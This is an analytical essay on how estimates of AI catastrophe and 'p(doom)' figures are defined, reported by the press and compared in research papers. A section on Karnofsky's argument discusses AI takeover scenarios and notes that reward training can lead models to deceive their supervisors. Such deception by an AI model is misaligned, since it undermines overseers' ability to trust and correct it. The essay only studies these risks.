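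The same question applies to the Delphi study. Its estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12% with pragmatic mitigations, but that drop measures the effect of the mitigations only if the experts kept everything else the same between the two scenarios. The same experts answered for both, so the drop can't come from differences between pessimistic and optimistic respondents. But an expert who imagined a world that takes cost-effective precautions may also have imagined more cooperative companies.

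### Avoiding takeover with little further effort

Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that it was "more likely than not under current conditions" that AI systems would turn on humans. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, was less pessimistic in 2023, arguing that humanity had a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the research fields and communities devoted to preventing one hardly grew in size or influence and had no surprising insights.

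Karnofsky thought the first AI systems of roughly human ability might turn out to be easy to make safe. A model that learns from huge amounts of human writing may already have the concept of doing what its supervisor intends. A little more training might then be enough to make it act on that concept, especially if supervisors judged each step of its work and not only the final result. He also listed precautions that needed no breakthrough, such as training some AI systems to find signs of danger in others and trying to provoke bad behavior before release.

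If this worked, safe systems could greatly outnumber dangerous ones. People could use the safe systems to find an alignment method that works for more powerful AI, to demonstrate the danger clearly enough to bring about strict regulation, or to make computers much harder to attack. Karnofsky thought each of these was plausible, though he didn't predict that any would happen. He thought someone nearly certain of disaster would have to rule them all out.

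He considered three replies. AI might go from human level to far beyond it too quickly for safe systems to help. It might be very hard to build a human-level system without ambitious goals of its own. Or attack might be so much easier than defence that a few dangerous systems could defeat many safe ones. He found all three plausible but thought each less than 50% likely. Together they could still make the risk high, because any one might be enough. If they were independent and each had a 40% chance, the chance that at least one was true would be 78%.

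Karnofsky's claim is weaker than it may sound. He used "a real chance" to mean more than 10%, so his argument is compatible with a takeover risk of almost 90%. Lifland's 25% chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan D is consistent with his claim. Karnofsky was arguing against people such as Yudkowsky, who thought survival was almost impossible without a far better effort. His condition also differs from "no effort", because companies would still take precautions for commercial reasons. Christiano gave much higher risks for no effort than for realistic effort. Karnofsky was discussing only takeover, not the other ways AI might go badly.

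He didn't conclude that people could relax. He thought extra work was most valuable when the outcome could go either way, and simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose a safety programme triples the odds of avoiding a takeover:

| Chance of avoiding takeover without the programme | With the programme | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 2 |
| 25% | 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 96% | 6 |

The baseline chance of avoiding catastrophe affects what people should do as well as how worried they should be. Someone who puts it at 1% may reasonably seek an unlikely breakthrough instead of modest improvements, while someone who puts it at 25% has good reason to pursue regulation, security and ordinary research all at once.

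Karnofsky was optimistic in 2023 partly because the best models then learned mostly by predicting text, with only a small amount of training by reward. He expected the situation to get worse as developers began to reward models for the results of long tasks, because a model can sometimes get a good result by deceiving its supervisors. Developers now rely heavily on that kind of training, so a "no further effort" baseline would start from a less favourable position today than it did in 2023.

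## How the press and reports compare figures that differ in kind

Lifland and Karnofsky explained what their estimates assumed, but most people encounter a probability of AI catastrophe second-hand, after someone has shortened it. In September 2026, newspapers in several countries repeated a figure that came from one sentence on X. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied the same night that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Axios reprinted his post in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

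This table checks Hubinger's post against the five things a probability of catastrophe has to specify:

| | What Hubinger wrote | What he left open |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI kills "all humans" | Whether it counts if people use AI to do the killing |
| Horizon | "Within the next decade" | Little, since this normally means by September 2036 |
| Condition | None | How likely he thought superintelligence was by then |
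| Intervention assumption | None | How much safety work and regulation he expected |
| Kind of figure | What he "personally" thinks | Whether he had allowed for other people's views |

He specified the event and the date, but GDN Online, a news site in Bahrain, pointed out that he did not explain how AI might wipe people out. His next sentence was about Anthropic's lack of a plan to align superintelligence, so he probably had loss of control in mind. Gaydio, a British radio station, reported that he considered the risk from present models low and was worried about AI that builds smarter versions of itself. His figure therefore includes some chance that nobody builds such AI by the date he gave. If he thought such AI had a 50% chance of arriving by then (an invented figure), and saw no other route to extinction, he would put the risk at over 20% if it does arrive.

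"More than 10%" is also only a lower limit. Someone whose estimate was either 11% or 60% could have written it.

### From "the next decade" to "by 2030"

Many reports conveyed the statement accurately. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* kept both the "more than" and the ten-year timeframe. Fortune (2026) reported both men's claims and kept Coxon's "end of the decade" separate from Hubinger's "next decade".

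The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combines a number from Hubinger with a date from Coxon, who had given no percentage. The summary directly below it reports both men correctly. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger word for word but a few lines later calls his figure the chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030".

Both articles give the wrong time horizon, which makes the danger look closer than Hubinger said it was. If he put the ten-year risk at exactly 10% and the risk was the same every year, the yearly risk would be about 1%, and the total by the end of 2030 would be 4.4%. A 10% total by then would require a yearly risk of about 2.4%. Hubinger's figure has no upper limit, so he might still agree with the headline, though readers can't tell from his post. If he privately put the ten-year risk at 30%, for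 example, the same calculation would give 14% by the end of 2030.

"Within the decade" is harder to judge, because some readers will take it to mean the next ten years and others to mean before 2030. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) uses the phrase below the headline but has "within the next decade" in the text. *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026) also has "within the decade", but attributes the claim to people in the industry and gives no probability, so it is a fair account of Coxon's claim. Axios opened its report with a warning from three Anthropic researchers that AI could destroy humans "this decade". That is true of Coxon, but about two thirds of Hubinger's ten years fall after 2029.

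Leaving out the date did less harm. The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* gives no time frame. A risk of more than 10% within ten years is also a risk of more than 10% overall, so the headline follows from what Hubinger wrote, though it makes his claim sound less urgent.

Other reports changed the condition attached to a figure or the person it was attributed to. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reproduces the post but opens by saying that the 10% applies "without proper safeguards", a condition Hubinger had not stated. If his figure was an overall estimate that allowed for the chance of good safeguards, he would put the risk without them higher, just as Ord's 1 in 6 becomes 1 in 3 if people carry on as usual. In that case, the added condition makes him sound less worried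 than he is. The headline also understates his concern by dropping "more than" before the 10%.

Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) reported that "Anthropic researchers" had put the odds in double digits. In a television interview carried by the Minnesota public broadcaster TPT, the journalist Amrith Ramkumar paraphrased Hubinger as saying "We think" where he had written "I personally think". Samuel Marks, a third Anthropic researcher, had said that same night that senior employees tended to be more concerned, but he gave no number. The plural wording makes one person's opinion look like several that agree. The direction of this error is unknown, because the estimates of Hubinger's colleagues might be higher or lower than his.

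### Dario Amodei's 25%

The Forecasting Research Institute words its own questions carefully, but its announcement of AIRO, a dashboard of forecasts by AI models, opens by comparing unlike figures. To show that forecasts of catastrophic risk "vary wildly", it writes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated "a 25% chance of human extinction" within the next few decades, and then gives the LEAP experts' figures for an AI catastrophe, 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

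The announcement links to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), which reports on an onstage interview in Washington that September. Jim VandeHei, the head of Axios, asked Amodei for his "p(doom)". Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". In the report, he gives no date and does not mention extinction. Axios explained p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity, which is probably why the later account mentions extinction.

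Amodei's two figures add up to 100%, so taken literally, "really, really badly" includes every outcome that isn't very good, even a merely disappointing one. He was probably speaking loosely, but either way a reader can't tell how much of the 25% is extinction.

Amodei's 25% has no stated time horizon, which may make his disagreement with the experts look larger than it is. His figure is about 83 times the experts' figure for 2030 and 12.5 times their figure for 2050, but only five times the 5% they gave for 2100 in the same survey.

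Because the two figures describe different events, comparing them could overstate or understate the real gap. The experts estimated the chance that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. If Amodei's bad outcomes include a permanent dictatorship that most people survive, part of his 25% falls outside the experts' question, and the real gap is smaller. But if he meant extinction, his probability for the experts' broader event would probably be higher than 25%, and the real gap would be larger.

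Another difference is that the experts' figures are medians, which don't show the range of individual estimates. Some members of the panel may well agree with Amodei, so comparing his estimate with the median makes him look more isolated than he may be.

Other publications interpreted the same remark differently. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took it to cover misuse of AI and threats to the systems that society depends on, as well as existential risks. Windows Central wrote of AI "dooming us all", although the web address of its article connects the 25% with job losses. A few months earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had given Amodei's figure as 10% to 25% and defined p(doom) as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity. The later Axios report says he had given the 25% figure before, so the two reports don't show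 that he moved to the top of his range over the summer.

*Behind the Curtain* also quotes Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, who was optimistic about the "p(doom) scenarios" but thought "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". He argued that the higher the risk gets, the more likely humanity is to rally against it. Like Ord, he distinguished the risk before people respond from the risk afterwards, but he gave no numbers. The article puts him next to Amodei and Elon Musk, whose figures could be either kind.

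### Numbers that seem to confirm one another

After Hubinger's post, Axios listed his figure with Hinton's 10% to 20%, Musk's "as high as 20%" and Amodei's 25%. Hubinger's figure, more than 10% within ten years, is the lowest in the list and the only one with a time limit. It may still be a much stronger claim than 20% at any time, because a 20% risk spread evenly over a century would be about 2% in the first decade. The list therefore probably makes Hubinger's estimate look more ordinary than it was.

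In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) warns readers that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. The article includes a chart from the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, in which experts gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm from 2025 to 2030 under business as usual. It also cites p(doom) estimates of around 20% from Musk and 10% to 25% from Amodei.

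These numbers are close together by coincidence. The Delphi study counted harm as catastrophic if it caused at least $100 billion in losses or a million deaths, far below what people normally call doom. The chart's description gives the years and the business-as-usual assumption but leaves out this threshold. A reader who assumes the chart is about doom will greatly overestimate what the experts fear by 2030. It would also be a mistake to apply the chart's dates to Musk and Amodei, who did not set that deadline.

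Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability that AI causes human extinction, then lists figures for five people, from Sam Altman's "more than 0%" to Yudkowsky's "more than 95%". She takes the spread as a sign that the numbers are made up. Some of the spread comes from combining answers to different questions. But her larger point doesn't depend on the list, because she also cites the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, where people answered the same question and their estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 still ranged from 0% to about 75%.

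### Lists in research papers

Papers written for researchers make similar comparisons. An appendix to *The AI Risk Spectrum* begins with a survey in which AI researchers gave an average "extinction risk" of 14.4% within 100 years. It then describes individual estimates as ranging from effectively zero to near certainty, and lists twelve people, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9% to the investor Marc Andreessen at 0%.

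AI Impacts ran the survey in 2023, and its questions about extinction also included permanent disempowerment. Calling the result an extinction risk overstates what the researchers said about extinction, as did the claim about "half of AI researchers". Christiano's entry is 46%, his figure for humanity ruining its future in any way within ten years of powerful AI, but he gave 20% for most people dying. Hinton's entry is 10% to 20%, which understates his own view because he adjusted it for other people's opinions.

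After the list, the appendix warns that many experts give no timeframe and that definitions of doom vary, but it doesn't say which entries the warning applies to. To correct the list, a reader would have to look up all twelve people.

One of the appendix's sources was a collection of p(doom) figures kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) uses the same collection but lists Hinton at 50%. The appendix probably gives his figure after he weighed other experts' views, while the economics paper gives roughly his figure before he did so. Someone who read both papers might mistake this difference for a change of mind.

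Growiec and Prettner break the risk into four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives within some period (p₁), that it takes over if it arrives (p₂), that its goals then conflict with ours (p₃), and that an AI whose goals were good at first can't correct them when something goes wrong (p₄). Doom, which they define as extinction or permanent disempowerment, can happen in two ways:

p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

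If all four probabilities are 50%, the first route contributes 12.5% and the second 6.25%, for a total of about 19%. The paper matches this total with the 20% that PauseAI lists for Yoshua Bengio. It does the same for eight other entries, with a warning that the values are its own illustrations and not the views of the people named.

The formula gives an unconditional probability, but some of the listed figures may be conditional. Growiec and Prettner match Yudkowsky's "more than 95%" with a scenario named after his book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which p₁ is 95% and both takeover and conflicting goals are certain. But the book's title is a conditional claim. If the 95% is conditional too, the table overstates Yudkowsky's unconditional estimate, and the size of the error depends on how likely he thinks a ban is.

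The figures in the table also cover different events and time horizons. The superforecasters' 0.38% covers only extinction by 2100, so it understates the probability of an outcome that includes disempowerment. Hinton's 50% has no date. Growiec and Prettner write that anyone who estimates the four probabilities must also choose a time horizon, but they don't give one for any of the nine scenarios.

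The paper also cites Ord as putting the probability of human extinction by 2100 at about 1 in 6, with AI contributing 10 percentage points. Ord's figures are for existential catastrophe, which people may survive, and run to about 2120. Presenting them as figures for extinction by 2100 overstates his estimate on both counts. An earlier footnote quotes Ord's definition correctly, which suggests the mistake is easy to make even for people who know the difference. Just before citing Ord, the paper reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus put extinction or near-extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3 percentage points. Ord's figure for AI is more than three times theirs, but much of the gap could come from futures in which people survive.

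None of this weakens the paper's main conclusion much. Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk a benevolent planner should accept in return for faster economic growth, and they decline to predict the real probability. They conclude that even a small chance of extinction would justify spending far more on AI safety. They also write that, to their knowledge, nobody has collected expert estimates of their four probabilities. But Carlsmith's reviewers, and the superforecasters who followed them, had answered closely related questions with explicit conditions.

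*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) mistakenly compares conditional and unconditional probabilities in a table of estimates of how likely superintelligence is to cause an existential catastrophe. The table lists 18% from a 2014 survey of experts, 5% from a later survey, and 10% from Ord. The surveys asked respondents to assume that human-level AI exists, while Ord's 10% includes a 50% chance that nobody builds AI more intelligent than humanity within the period it covers. If such AI is built, his estimate is 20%. The table therefore makes Ord look little more than half as worried as the experts in the first survey, when he was slightly more worried.

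McAleese points out that Ord's figure already allowed for a serious effort to reduce the risk, and would be much higher without one. McAleese then estimates the danger if someone had built superintelligence in 2022, before researchers had done much work on alignment. He reasons that the answer must be between Ord's 10% and perhaps 90%, and chooses 50%. Since the question assumes that the AI exists, the lower limit should have been 20%. That hardly affects the result, because 50% is still near the middle of the range. McAleese was comparing AI with dangers such as asteroid strikes, at about 1 in a million per century, and needed only the right order of magnitude.

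### Sorting figures before comparing them

Michael Aird's database of existential risk estimates keeps conditional and unconditional figures on separate sheets. Anyone who copied one column from it would avoid McAleese's mistake, because Ord's 10% and 20% would never appear in the same list. Separate sheets still leave differences in the event and the horizon, so those need columns of their own. This table does the same for some of the figures in the lists above:

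| Figure | Assumes | Event | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 20% | AI more intelligent than humanity | Existential catastrophe | About 2120 |
| Christiano, 46% | Powerful AI | Humanity ruins its future | Ten years after it arrives |
| Ord, 10% | Nothing | Existential catastrophe | About 2120 |
| Hubinger, over 10% | Nothing stated | Extinction | September 2036 |
| Superforecasters, 0.38% | Nothing | Extinction | 2100 |
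| LEAP experts, 2% | Nothing | Over 10% of people die | 2050 |
| Amodei, 25% | Nothing stated | Things go "really, really badly" | None |

A chart can convey the same information with symbols. The shape of each point might show the event, its colour the time horizon, and its fill (solid or hollow) the condition. Readers would then see which points they can compare without having to remember a warning in the text.

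No two rows of the table match in every column, but some comparisons are still possible. The superforecasters gave 0.38% for extinction by 2100, which implies at most 0.38% for extinction by 2036. Hubinger's figure for 2036 is over 10%, at least 26 times as high. The difference in horizon can only make this disagreement look smaller than it is, so the disagreement is real, although the estimates were made four years apart and AI progressed in between. Hubinger also disagrees with the typical LEAP expert, who gave a lower probability to a wider event over a longer period. Amodei's figure cannot be compared with the experts' in this way, because nobody knows whether his event is wider or narrower than theirs.

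Sorting estimates can't fill in details that a speaker left out. Amodei gave no time horizon, so any database would have to leave that field blank. A list also needs the date of each estimate. AIRO's launch announcement put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 6%, but some weeks later Harford reported AIRO's figure as less than 5%. The dashboard changes every week, so both figures may have been correct at the time.

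### Whether exchanging the figures helps

Harford doubts that better labels would make these conversations useful. He describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock made experts' forecasts testable by tying each one to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. But he calls waiting to see whether everyone dies "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic". He adds that people also make predictions for reasons other than accuracy, such as small talk, attention and reputation. He doubts that a "ritual exchange" of such numbers is the right way to start a serious discussion about regulating AI or preventing a disaster.

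He adds that even a correct forecast may not help anyone decide what to do. A large mainframe maker once carefully forecast the world's total demand for computing power but didn't ask what kind of machine would supply it, and much of that power went into laptops and game consoles. Similarly, someone who knew that a P(doom) of 10% was exactly right still wouldn't know whether to guard first against engineered viruses or against AI systems that escape control.

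Yudkowsky's remaining objections in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* support Harford. He thinks most people lack the calibration training to state such a number meaningfully, and that in practice it works like "some sort of weird astrological sign" that shows which group someone belongs to. Shendruk calls P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that it distracts people from harms AI is already causing, such as fraud using fake videos.

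These are good objections to quoting undated probabilities of an undefined event, but weaker objections to estimating the risk at all. A lack of data doesn't make a danger small, and a government that ignores every estimate still has to act as if the risk were some size. Even a rough figure can distinguish people who think the danger is negligible from people who think it should affect policy.

The Forecasting Research Institute responds by asking narrower questions. AIRO has separate forecasts for biological, cyber and misalignment risks, which partly answers Harford's point about the mainframes. It also covers much smaller disasters, such as one that causes 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. It may soon be possible to check some of these forecasts, and Harford accepts that we might learn something about the larger risks from them. How much we can learn is uncertain, because a forecaster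 who is good at predicting cyberattacks may have no special knowledge about extinction.

The institute has also published preliminary forecasts that assume particular policies, which is close to the "action-conditional doom" that Yudkowsky asked for. Such forecasts are more useful for a decision than P(doom). For example, two hypothetical ministers both put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 10% if their governments do nothing new. One thinks that licensing the largest AI models would reduce it to 4%, and the other thinks it would reduce it only to 9.5%. They have the same P(doom), but the first has a much stronger reason to support licensing. A third minister, who thinks licensing would reduce the risk from 5% to 1%, also has more reason to support it than the second, even though the third minister's P(doom) is half as high.
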